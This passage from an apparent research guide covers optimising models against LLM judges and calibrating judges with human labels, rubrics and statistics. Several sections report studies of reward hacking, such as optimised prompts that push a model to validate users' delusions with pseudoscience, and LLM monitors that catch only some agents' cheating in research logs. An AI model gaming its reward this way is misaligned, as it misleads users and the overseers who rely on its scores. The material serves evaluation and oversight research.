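A researcher then asked the same model, in an ordinary conversation, to review the experiments and suggest something new. Its suggestion was to use only the training pairs with a clear preference, and to train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. This took the researcher about five minutes. The resulting recipe scored 62.8 percent, or 64.8 percent with a larger adapter.

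Prolific then had 305 people make 1,507 comparisons of answers from the four trained models and the untrained one. The table shows how often each trained model beat the untrained one. People could also answer "about equal", and the width of the intervals suggests that the win rates exclude those answers.

| Recipe | Agreement with GPT-4's labels | Win rate against the untrained model | 95 percent interval |
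|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, default recipe | 46.4% | 52.7% | 44.2–61.0% |
| Loop, final best | 49.2% | 52.1% | 43.2–60.8% |
| After the conversation, smaller adapter | 62.8% | 66.4% | 57.6–74.2% |
| After the conversation, larger adapter | 64.8% | 59.7% | 50.9–67.9% |

People preferred both recipes from the conversation to the untrained model. It is unclear whether they also preferred the loop's own recipes, because both intervals for those include 50 percent.

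Prolific also argues that the score stopped tracking human taste near the top. It thinks the larger adapter made the model write more like GPT-4 than people wanted. Some participants complained about long or robotic answers, which fits this view. But in direct comparisons with the smaller adapter, the larger one won 52.1 percent of the time, with an interval from 43.2 to 60.9 percent, so the top two recipes were statistically tied. A ranking based on all the comparisons put the smaller adapter first, which is weak evidence that the larger one was worse.

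Prolific also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the score and people's preferences, but with only four recipes, a random order would do at least as well one time in six. The study also couldn't test for overoptimisation, because the unsupervised loop never raised its score far enough.

Prolific also concludes that a person can help an agent that is stuck. The agent had listed adapters as a possibility after its tenth experiment but never tried them, so it did seem to need a push. It is less clear that the push had to come from a person, because there was only one run and nobody tried an automatic reminder to review progress, which Prolific suggests might work. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), where agents designed tests for other agents, a one-sentence statement of what to build helped only a little. Detailed instructions and hand-picked source material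 helped much more. Five minutes of general advice may therefore have been unusually effective in Prolific's case.

### Are exploits easier to spot in a prompt?

When a prompt states an exploit, a person can find it by reading the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* tested how often this works. The researchers ran GEPA on three tasks with known exploits, and also trained the same model on the same scores with reinforcement learning. For each reply that used the exploit, an LLM judge checked whether the optimised prompt stated it. For the trained models, the judge checked the reasoning written before the reply.

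Among models that used the exploit often, it was stated more consistently in prompts than in reasoning. The difference was largest in the word game. At similar rates of exploitation, the share stated was 0.93 for prompts from runs where the researchers asked for exploits, and 0.01 for trained models' reasoning. For prompts produced without that request, the share was 0.32, based on a single run. Asking for exploits made almost no difference on the multiple-choice questions with misleading hints.

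The size of the advantage also depends on the judge. The third task rewarded the model for agreeing with a delusional belief, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. As the judge, GPT-5 found the exploit stated in 45 percent of cases from the trained models that did this most often. The researchers estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it stated in about 75 percent, which would have reduced the prompts' advantage but not eliminated it.

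Someone who reads a prompt can also remove an exploit from it, and the researchers tested this with an LLM in place of a person. In the word game, when the LLM was given a specific definition of the exploit, the average rate of exploitation fell from 47 to 25 percent and the true score rose from 0.39 to 0.49. With a general definition of an exploit, the rate fell only to 43 percent. The LLM didn't treat an instruction to leave out the critique as a problem, because it hadn't been told that users had asked for one. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. A human reviewer would presumably also need to know the task well.

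Some prompts encourage an exploit without stating it. One told the model to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A prompt also doesn't need to mention bad behaviour that the model already shows. In an early version of the word game, the model rarely criticised its own work whatever the prompt said, so the optimised prompts didn't mention this behaviour.

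The comparison favours prompts in one respect, because the researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, and more complicated exploits often appear in a model's reasoning. The advantage also applies more to short documents than to long records of an agent's work. Li and colleagues compiled 169 records of agents' research that contained cheating. The agent itself had cheated in 41, and a language model had inserted the cheating afterwards in the other 128. The median record had 264 commands, and the median number involved in cheating was one. The best LLM monitor they tested had an F1 score of only about 65 percent at finding the commands involved in cheating.

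### Prompts compared with weights

A developer can compare two versions of a prompt line by line, but can't usefully do the same with billions of weights. Even a readable edit can have unexpected effects, though. In one of Wahi's suites, four cases timed out because the system kept trying to use unavailable tools. Adding an instruction not to do this fixed only two of them, because an earlier line in the prompt told the system to read a file first. Moving the new instruction above that line and stating that it took priority fixed all four.

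Developers can easily go back to an earlier prompt or an earlier set of weights if they kept a copy. With a prompt, they can also delete one bad instruction and keep the rest. This is harder with weights, because it is hard even to tell which part of training caused a behaviour.

Weights have the advantage when it comes to limiting change. Training can include a penalty on the KL divergence, the measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi gives a limit on how much the judge's average overestimate of quality can then grow:

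increase in overestimate ≤ M × √(KL divergence / 2)

Here M is the width of the range of possible judge errors. If scores and true quality both run from 0 to 1, the error can be from −1 to 1, so M is 2. A KL divergence of 0.02 then limits the increase to 0.2, or 20 points on a 100-point scale. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the model changes very little.

A cap on edits gives no such guarantee, because it limits changes to the text rather than changes in behaviour. One edit can replace a large block of instructions, and small edits can add up over many rounds. The same formula would apply to a prompt if the developer measured the KL divergence of its outputs, but companies that host models often don't provide the access this requires.

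Even a method that can make only limited changes can do a lot of damage if those changes are enough to exploit the judge's error. Wahi shows this with a calculation for a system that can give five answers and starts with an average true quality of 0.31. A flexible method, representing training, can shift probability freely among the answers. A restricted method, representing prompt edits, can shift it only in a fixed pattern and up to a limit.

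When the judge overrates rare, poor answers, quality under the flexible method rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The restricted method can't concentrate on the rare answers, and its quality ends at 0.60. But when the judge overrates a bad answer that is already common, the restricted method reaches it easily, and quality falls to 0.04. Real prompts don't follow such a simple pattern, so we can't infer from this example how often either outcome occurs.

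Optimising a prompt may also achieve less than reinforcement learning. On two of the three tasks in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning, although GEPA needed far fewer replies from the model. A developer might therefore optimise a prompt first and then train a model on the outputs from that prompt. That training could build any exploit in those outputs into the weights, and deleting the original instruction would no longer remove it.

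## How is a judge calibrated with a rubric and human-labelled examples?

To calibrate a judge, people label a sample of real outputs, turn their reasons for those labels into a rubric, and revise the judge's prompt until its verdicts match most of the labels. They then measure the remaining error on labels they set aside. The labels matter most for deciding which criteria belong in the rubric. When researchers had models revise rubrics without labels, the judges became stricter, more lenient or more consistent with one another, but did not agree more with people.

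Suppose a broadband company's chatbot answers about 1,000 customers a day, and the company wants an LLM judge to decide whether each reply resolves the customer's problem.

### Deciding what the verdict is for

The team first writes down what will happen after each verdict. The judge will read the day's replies overnight, and staff will contact every customer whose reply it rejects. Rejecting a good reply wastes about three minutes of staff time, while accepting a bad one may leave a customer offline. So the team wants the judge to catch at least 80 percent of bad replies and to reject no more than 20 percent of good ones. The team sets these targets before seeing any results, so that it isn't tempted to settle for whatever the judge achieves.

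*Build an expert judge*, a Google guide on Chrome for Developers, also starts with how serious each kind of mistake is. It aims to catch every toxic slogan, even if that means some false alarms, but treats misses and false alarms as equally serious when the judge checks whether a slogan suits a brand. The guide counts a failed output as the "positive" case, so its "false positives" are good outputs that the judge rejects, the reverse of the usage above.

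### Choosing the replies

The team needs real chatbot replies, including enough bad ones. If 16 percent of replies are bad, a random 100 would contain only about 16 bad ones. So the team takes 50 replies at random and 50 from conversations where something probably went wrong, such as when the customer wrote again the next day. The random half contains 8 bad replies and the other half 32, which makes 40 bad and 60 good.

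The team can estimate how often the chatbot fails only from the random half, so it records where each reply came from. Failures that led to a second message may also be easier to spot than ones where the customer gave up.

Adding flawed examples to a test set can hide that a judge is too strict. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a judge using one rubric rejected 94 percent of correct reports. On a test set where 90 percent of reports were flawed, its accuracy would still be 89 percent.

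hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, suggests covering different product features, situations and types of user. For the broadband company, that might include a confused new customer asking about a bill and an impatient one giving the wrong account number. A language model can write customer messages for any missing combination, but the real chatbot should write the replies. The guide starts with about 30 examples and adds more until they stop revealing new kinds of failure.

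It also recommends fixing obvious faults before building a judge. For example, if most of the first 20 replies give an old phone number, the team should correct the chatbot and draw a new sample.

### Labelling the replies twice

The team shuffles the 100 replies and sets 40 aside for the final test. Two experienced support agents then label the other 60, starting with a batch of 30. They work separately, marking each reply as a pass or a fail and writing down why. Both can see the customer's account and whether there was a network fault at the time, and the judge will need the same information.

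The expert's reasons should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, according to the hamel.dev guide. In one of its examples, a customer can't log in and the assistant tells them to reset their password. The expert fails the reply because it didn't consider other causes, such as a locked account, or acknowledge the customer's frustration. The judge couldn't have learned either point from the label "fail" alone.

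On the first batch, the agents both pass 14 replies, both fail 8 and disagree on 8. They agree on 73 percent of the replies, but their kappa is 0.45, below the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers requires before building the judge.

Most of the disagreements are about replies that tell the customer to restart the router. One agent passes them because restarting is the right first step, and the other fails them because the customer may still be offline afterwards. They decide that such a reply passes if it also says what to do when restarting doesn't work. They relabel the first batch under this rule and then label the next 30 separately. This time they agree on 26, with a kappa of 0.72. They discuss the remaining disagreements, and the head of support settles any they can't resolve.

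The two guides disagree about how many labellers to use. hamel.dev recommends one leading expert, which keeps the standard consistent. Chrome for Developers warns that the judge will inherit that person's biases. It prefers three or more labellers, so that a majority can settle disagreements, but considers two a good compromise. A person working alone can check whether their standard is stable by relabelling a random tenth of the items a week later, without looking at the first labels.

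The team should choose labellers whose standard it wants the judge to apply, because adding more labellers doesn't make up for choosing the wrong ones. Narayanan found that the same judge agreed with experts far more than with crowdworkers.

Chrome for Developers also suggests having an LLM draft the labels for experts to correct. This saves time but is risky for a test set, because people may accept a plausible draft they would not have written themselves. The judge would then seem to agree with people more than it does.

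### Why the criteria change during labelling

The rule about restarting the router didn't exist until the agents had read some replies. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they often work out what those criteria are while grading.

The researchers watched nine practitioners build checks for a program that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Five of the nine added criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, or changed their interpretation of existing ones. Two at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most to be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the program could extract "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant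 twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades.

The sessions allowed only about 40 minutes with the tool, which was too short to test whether the criteria would settle with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because the criteria depended on the program's output, which will change with a new model or prompt.

A team can allow for drift by labelling in batches and relabelling earlier items whenever a criterion changes. The broadband company's agents label the 40 test replies only after the rubric is settled. If those replies reveal another missing criterion, the team adds them to the examples used to revise the judge and draws a new test set.

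### Turning reasons into a rubric

The agents group their written reasons and turn each group into a yes-or-no question. Their first rubric has four:

1. Does the reply address the problem that the customer described?
2. Are its facts and instructions right for this customer's account and equipment?
3. Does it say what to do if the suggested fix fails?
4. Does it include everything else the customer needs to solve the problem?

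For all four questions, "yes" is the good answer. This avoids a confusion that Han and Kim found when they tested judges on a HealthBench criterion that is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a test answer had asked for more information and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met.

The rubric leaves out politeness, because a polite reply can be useless. The team also uses ordinary code to check that links work. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study preferred code for checking format, length and specific phrases, partly because they could read and correct it themselves.

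The fourth question is open-ended, to catch omissions nobody anticipated. Asgari and colleagues tested judges on reports about security weaknesses in invented cloud-computing accounts. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an overall verdict without a rubric, it passed every report that had missed a planted weakness. A rubric with an open question about other weaknesses caught every report that had missed a weakness the rubric's author hadn't anticipated.

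Each extra question also gives the judge another chance to reject a good reply. Suppose a reply must pass every question, and the judge wrongly fails 5 percent of good replies on each one, independently. Then 81 percent of good replies pass a rubric with four questions, but only 60 percent pass one with ten. The rule for combining the answers can therefore matter more than the wording of the questions. With one of the rubrics that Asgari and colleagues tested, allowing a single "no" raised the pass rate for correct reports from 6 to 69 percent.

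hamel.dev strongly prefers a pass-or-fail verdict to a score from 1 to 5, because nobody knows what to do with a 3. Asgari and colleagues found a further problem with scores. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Claude Haiku passed 12.5 percent of correct reports, Sonnet 56 percent and Opus 79 percent. With a hand-written checklist, all three passed at least 96 percent. If a task does need a numeric score, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 5, though the best scale varied between tasks.

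A model can suggest criteria, but people should choose among them. Shankar and colleagues compared criteria chosen by people with those from a fully automatic method. For product descriptions, four checks based on the human choices caught 73 percent of bad outputs, while nine automatic checks caught 49 percent. Both sets wrongly failed 39 percent of good outputs. For summaries of medical calls, the human choices reduced the number of checks from five to three without changing their accuracy. The researchers had both graded the outputs and chosen the criteria, which probably helped their choices.

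### Dividing the labels

The team uses its 100 labelled replies for three purposes:

| Use | Good replies | Bad replies | Who may look at them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the judge's prompt | 4 | 4 | Everyone, including the judge |
| Tuning set, for finding and fixing mistakes | 32 | 20 | Everyone, but the prompt doesn't contain them |
| Test set, for one final measurement | 24 | 16 | Only the labellers until the final test |

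The examples shown to the judge can't be reused to test it, because they include the answers. Results on the tuning set also overstate how good the judge is, because the team keeps changing the prompt until the judge does well on that set.

Near-duplicates can spoil the separation between the two parts. If the chatbot sent the same reply to 12 customers during a network fault, all 12 should go into the same part. Han and Kim divided their data by article or conversation so that no source text appeared in both parts.

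### Reading the disagreements

The team gives the judge the rubric, the eight examples and each customer's account details. It asks the judge for a short reason and an answer to each question, and counts a reply as a pass only if all four answers are yes. On the tuning set, the judge passes 8 of the 20 bad replies and rejects 6 of the 32 good ones. The team reads all 14 disagreements and looks for the cause.

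| At fault | Cases | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 6 | It accepted instructions for a router that the customer doesn't own | Put the router model beside the reply in the prompt |
| Rubric | 5 | It made the judge reject a correct answer about a bill because the answer didn't mention what to do if a fix failed | Ask the third question only when the customer has to try a fix |
| Label | 3 | Both agents overlooked a refund for the wrong month | Correct the label |

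If the agents recheck only the labels that the judge disagreed with, every correction will raise the measured agreement. They should also recheck some labels that the judge agreed with, without knowing which are which or seeing the judge's explanation.

When a rubric has many questions, it helps to work out which ones cause the mistakes. Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each rejected output equally among the questions it failed. If a good reply fails the second and third questions, each gets half the blame. If a bad reply fails only the fourth, that question gets all the credit, and deleting it would let the reply through. A question is a good candidate for removal if it gets a lot of blame and is never the only one that a bad reply fails. A question with no credit may still be useful, because the sample may not include the fault it is meant to detect.

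After two more rounds, the judge meets both targets on the tuning set. The team then freezes the prompt, rubric, model version and settings, and runs the judge once on the test set. It catches 13 of the 16 bad replies (81 percent) and rejects 4 of the 24 good ones (17 percent), so it just meets the targets. Missing one more bad reply would have put its catch rate below 80 percent, and the small sample leaves these rates quite uncertain.

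At these rates, staff would contact about 130 customers who still needed help and 140 who didn't on a typical day. The company can now decide whether that is worth the time.

If the judge had failed, the team could have added the 40 replies to the tuning set, but it would have needed new replies for the next test. Chrome for Developers suggests a final test of 15 to 20 samples. With this team's mix of good and bad replies, that would include only six to eight bad ones.

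### When rewording the rubric didn't help

Wahi spent six rounds trying to improve a judge that rated code too generously on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge gave one service 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1 because the service leaked memory until it crashed. In four of the rounds, Wahi made the rubric stricter or told the judge to check its work. In the last round, Wahi kept the rubric the same and had the judge write its reasons before its score.

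| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for subscriptions left open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

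The final change added 9.3 percentage points, or five exact matches. A language model writes its answer in order, so a score written first can't draw on the explanation after it. Wahi suggests that the model then writes reasons to justify the score it has already given.

The gain over the original rubric is only three matches, and one of those could be due to chance variation between runs. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 items. A model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39, so some of the gain may be closer agreement with that model.

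Asking a judge to explain before giving its verdict doesn't always help. Han and Kim's judges agreed less with physicians when they used HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for the explanation first, than when they used their usual prompt. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the order may not be the cause. The task was also different from Wahi's, where the judge scored whole code directories rather than giving yes-or-no verdicts on medical answers. A team can easily try both orders on its own tuning set.

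### One rubric or several questions

Splitting a rubric into separate questions makes mistakes easier to trace, but it doesn't reliably make the judge more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

- Single rubric: the judge receives the whole rubric and gives one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
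- List of items: the judge checks each required item in a separate call, and software adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model divides the rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- DSPy: a program searches for a better version of the prompt.

The researchers tested five models on student essays, replies to harmful requests, biology answers, and agents' attempts to order DNA. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error against expert scores, as a percentage of the scoring scale. They didn't use every method on every task.

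| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| DSPy | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every task. But the list of items helped weaker models with the biology answers, where a rubric could contain up to 22 items. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the list cut the error from 26.3 to 15.5 percent.

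According to RAND's summary, the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. But the comparison is with weaker models that also used a single rubric, so it shows the benefit of a better model, not a better method. The DSPy results are also weak evidence about tuning a judge on human labels, because the program tuned its prompts on artificial examples that one model wrote and another scored. Dev and colleagues suspect that this made the prompts fit those examples too closely. All five judges are now old, and none was a reasoning model.

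If a team splits its rubric, asking each question in a separate call may work better. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. When the judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether a reply had followed instructions, using separate calls instead of one raised GPT-4o's Kendall's tau with people from 0.17 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.17 to 0.45. With all the questions in one call, the judges strongly favoured yes.

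The effect was much smaller for student essays, and sometimes reversed. On one essay topic, GPT-4o's tau for content was 0.65 with all the criteria in one call and 0.61 with separate calls. Even for instruction following, one overall score matched people's overall scores (a tau of 0.54 for GPT-4o) slightly better than the separate answers matched people's separate answers. This fits RAND's finding that splitting a rubric is not an improvement in itself.

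The broadband company could try asking its four questions in one call and in four separate calls, then compare the results on the tuning set. Four calls cost more, so they would be worth using only if they caught noticeably more bad replies.

### Which examples help

Huynh and colleagues also added three scored examples and some background to the separate calls. On one essay topic, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51. Across all three essay topics, it improved GPT-4o's agreement on every criterion. Because the researchers added the examples and background together, we can't tell which was responsible.

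The same change made almost no difference to the yes-or-no questions about instructions. GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.46 to 0.47, and Llama's fell from 0.45 to 0.43. The essay examples answered the same assignment as the essay being graded, while the instruction examples came with different questions. This may explain the different results and suggests that a team should take its examples from the task the judge will grade. For the broadband company, two replies about router faults, one good and one bad, would probably help the judge more than a polished example from another business.

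### Rewriting a rubric without human labels

Having a model review the rubric is much cheaper than collecting labels, but it can replace people's standard with the model's own. Asgari and colleagues compared hand-written rubrics for their security reports with rubrics that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote. The judge passed 96 to 98 percent of correct reports with the hand-written rubrics, but only 2 to 8 percent with Claude's, which required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing each weakness. Using a different Claude model as the judge changed the pass rate by only a few points.

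Asking Claude to review its rubric for gaps and ambiguities didn't help, and neither did having it write test reports and check the judge against them. Claude wrote the test reports to its own standard, so the judge agreed with its intended verdicts on at least 71 of the 72 but still rejected 94 percent of correct reports.

Human-style labels worked much better. The researchers showed Claude 36 reports, each with the correct pass-or-fail verdict and the judge's answers, and asked it to revise the rubric once. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 6 percent to over 80 percent. That share was 75 percent on the eight invented accounts that had supplied no labels, which is a fairer measure because the revision did not draw on them.

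They repeated the test with human labels, using answers that people had checked for made-up information. One revision based on 48 labelled answers raised the share of faithful answers that passed from 43 to 71 percent on new items. The judge still caught 89 percent of the unfaithful ones, down from 91. When Claude then reviewed the improved rubric without labels, the share of faithful answers that passed fell back to 46 percent, because Claude had removed an exception for minor inaccuracies that the earlier revision had added based on the labels.

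In the security task, reviewers deleted 186 questions. Of these, 78 had each been the only question to catch a particular flawed report, while only two had contributed to rejecting a correct one. Reviewers did much less damage when they could only delete or merge questions. All the judges and reviewers were Claude models, so other models might drift differently.

Wahi, by contrast, gained nothing by revising the rubric in response to labelled mistakes, perhaps because the starting point was different. Claude's rubric required things that nobody wanted, which labels could reveal. Wahi's judge often gave too little weight to serious faults even when the rubric specified how to score them, and more instructions may not fix that.

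Han and Kim tested whether disagreement between judges could be a cheap substitute for human labels. In their experiment, an editing model rewrote the 23 most disputed criteria, which raised agreement among five judges but not their agreement with people. As a control, the model rewrote 23 criteria chosen at random in a separate version. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests before running the evaluation.

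For news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure for several raters that corrects for chance. The random rewrites had almost no effect, so disagreement did help to find the unclear criteria. But agreement with the experts changed by only −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. It was slightly higher after the random rewrites than after the targeted ones, though that difference could be chance. On medical answers and chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement clearly changed. The medical test was weak because the edited criteria applied to only 15 percent of the items.

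Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. For example, if two judges disagree about whether "resolved" includes a promise that an engineer will call, the broadband company should ask its support agents.

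## How much do thirty or a hundred human labels establish, and for how long?

Thirty human labels can show that a judge is poor, but they can't show whether a decent one agrees with people 65 or 90 percent of the time. A hundred labels narrow that range to about 16 points. Either way, the labels measure the judge's errors only on the kind of output that people labelled. Once an optimisation loop changes the outputs, the judge's error rates may change too, and only new labels can reveal that.

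### What a small sample can show

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 24 of 30 randomly chosen outputs. The observed rate is 80 percent, but another 30 outputs would probably have given a different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval accounts for this by giving a range, calculated with a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which Arawjo recommends for a single percentage from a small sample. The last two rows are from the broadband company's final test.

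| Result | Observed rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees on 24 of 30 outputs | 80% | 63–90% |
| Judge agrees on 80 of 100 outputs | 80% | 71–87% |
| Judge agrees on 800 of 1,000 outputs | 80% | 77–82% |
| Judge catches 13 of 16 bad replies | 81% | 57–93% |
| Judge accepts 20 of 24 good replies | 83% | 64–93% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many labels. Measuring an agreement rate of 80 percent to within 5 points either way takes roughly 250.

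The company wanted its judge to catch at least 80 percent of bad replies, and the judge passed the test. Its true catch rate could easily be 60 percent, but the test did rule out the possibility that it misses most bad replies.

The false-positive rate is usually the least certain figure because it depends only on the bad outputs in the sample. If 20 percent of outputs are bad, a random sample of 30 will contain about six. A judge that accepts one of those six has an observed false-positive rate of 17 percent, with an interval from 3 to 56 percent. If a sample of 100 contains 20 bad outputs and the judge accepts four of them, the interval is 8 to 42 percent.

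A judge that agrees with people on 30 out of 30 outputs could still have a true agreement rate of 89 percent. Arawjo warns that statistical corrections based on such a sample will assume that the judge makes no errors. He suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects.

### Labels that the judge has already seen

These intervals assume that nobody used the labels to improve the judge. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge on 15 sets of files until it matched the human score on 80 percent of them. On all 54 sets, the same prompt matched only 51.9 percent. The 54 include the original 15, so the judge must have matched about 41 percent of the other 39.

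Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. A model rather than the engineers labelled the other 39 sets, so the drop may also reflect the change of labeller. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 is compatible with a true match rate as low as 55 percent.

Choosing the best of several prompts also inflates the score, through the winner's curse described earlier. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a prompt, each of which truly agrees with people 70 percent of the time. On 30 labels, the best of the ten will score about 83 percent on average if the versions make unrelated mistakes. Real versions share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

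Arawjo counts even informal changes as tuning, such as adjusting the prompt after reading a few disagreements. Holding back labels for a final test helps only if enough are held back. Most of Wahi's test suites held out four to eight cases, so one case could move the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

### Correcting a pass rate

Labels can also correct the judge's overall pass rate. Rearranging the earlier formula that links a judge's acceptance rate to its two error rates gives

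true rate = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. It works only if the judge accepts good outputs more often than bad ones.

The broadband company's judge passes about 73 percent of each day's replies. With a TPR of 0.833 and an FPR of 0.188, the corrected share of good replies is (0.73 − 0.188) / (0.833 − 0.188), or 84 percent. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to convert a target for the true rate into one for the judge's rate. If the company wanted 90 percent of replies to be good, the judge would need to pass about 77 percent.

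But the 84 percent is very uncertain, because the company estimated the TPR from 24 replies and the FPR from 16. Allowing for this, the interval runs from about 64 to 100 percent. In this case, ignoring the judge and counting the human labels gives a more precise estimate. People passed 42 of the 50 replies the company chose at random for labelling, which is also 84 percent, with an interval from 71 to 92.

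The corrected share of good replies is more sensitive to an error in the TPR than to one in the FPR, because most replies are good. If the true TPR were 75 percent instead of 83, the corrected share would rise from 84 to 96 percent. If the FPR were 10 percent instead of 19, it would rise only to 86 percent. A team estimating overall quality therefore needs plenty of labelled good outputs, but it needs labelled bad ones to estimate how many failures get through. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to allocate the labels that shortens the confidence interval.

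With too few labels, the formula can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, an error rate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected percentages were negative.

Leaving a weak judge uncorrected can be worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with a transaction agent. If such a judge reports defects in 10 percent of cases, the true rate could be from 29 to 56 percent, depending on the judge's false-alarm rate, which nobody had measured. The paper suggests about 200 human labels for a usable estimate.

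*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used more labels. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar, and people labelled 164 pairs. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the researchers had to assume the error rates were the same for those pairs.

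### Prediction-powered inference

Another method doesn't need separate error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, works as follows:

1. The judge scores every output.
2. People score a random sample of the same outputs.
3. On that sample, subtract the judge's average from the human average.
4. Add the difference to the judge's average on the remaining outputs.
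5. Calculate an interval that allows for chance in both the judge's scores and the human sample.

Suppose the judge passes 73 percent of a day's replies. In a random sample of 50 of them, people pass 84 percent and the judge passes 74 percent. PPI adds that 10-point difference to the judge's 73 percent, giving an estimate of 83 percent. PPI++, a refined version, gives the judge less weight when its scores correlate weakly with human scores.

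The fifth step matters because a team that only subtracted the average error would be treating it as exactly known. Arawjo demonstrates the danger with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six LLM judges scored the essays, and the average of their scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with people, which researchers often describe as substantial agreement. A test on the judges' scores found a difference between topics with a p-value of 0.00019, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the topics were truly equal.

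The difference came from the judges, which scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no clear difference between topics (p = 0.47). Applying PPI with 30 human labels per topic removed the false finding, raising the judges' p-value to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of labels, and the corrected scores showed a difference in 5 percent of them, about what chance would produce.

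PPI can also reveal an improvement that the judge missed. In a simulated example, a new prompt shortened an assistant's feedback and improved it by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge favoured long answers and scored the new version 0.08 points lower. With 15 labelled items per version, PPI estimated a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Over 60 simulated samples, the corrected gain averaged 1.46 points, and the correction changed the conclusion in about 63 percent of them.

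PPI needs a random sample. If people label only the outputs that look suspicious, the measured difference won't apply to the rest. The sample also has to be separate from the labels used to tune the judge. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system or group compared, and the accompanying software doesn't report corrected results from fewer than 15.

### What a few labels can improve

PPI corrects averages but not individual verdicts. Other methods use a small set of labels to adjust each score. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate a single underlying score from the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible rating. They then use human labels to learn which ranges of that score correspond to which human ratings. The method estimates few quantities, so it can work with few labels.

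They tested it with 20 to 320 labels, six judges and two sets of human ratings. Averaged across the judges, the adjusted scores consistently predicted human ratings better than the raw scores and gave more realistic probabilities. An ordinary logistic regression also beat the raw scores. Putting labelled examples into the judge's prompt did poorly by comparison.

With many more labels, the same method can show which features of an answer judges and people value differently. After allowing for other features, all six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did. Developers usually expect the opposite bias, so a team that penalised long answers without checking could move its judge's scores further from people's.

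Such adjustments often correct the scale without improving the ranking. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 methods on five datasets with four judges. Fourteen methods improved significantly on the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with people was 0.494 before and after. Rescaling can therefore help a team report a realistic average, but not choose better candidates.

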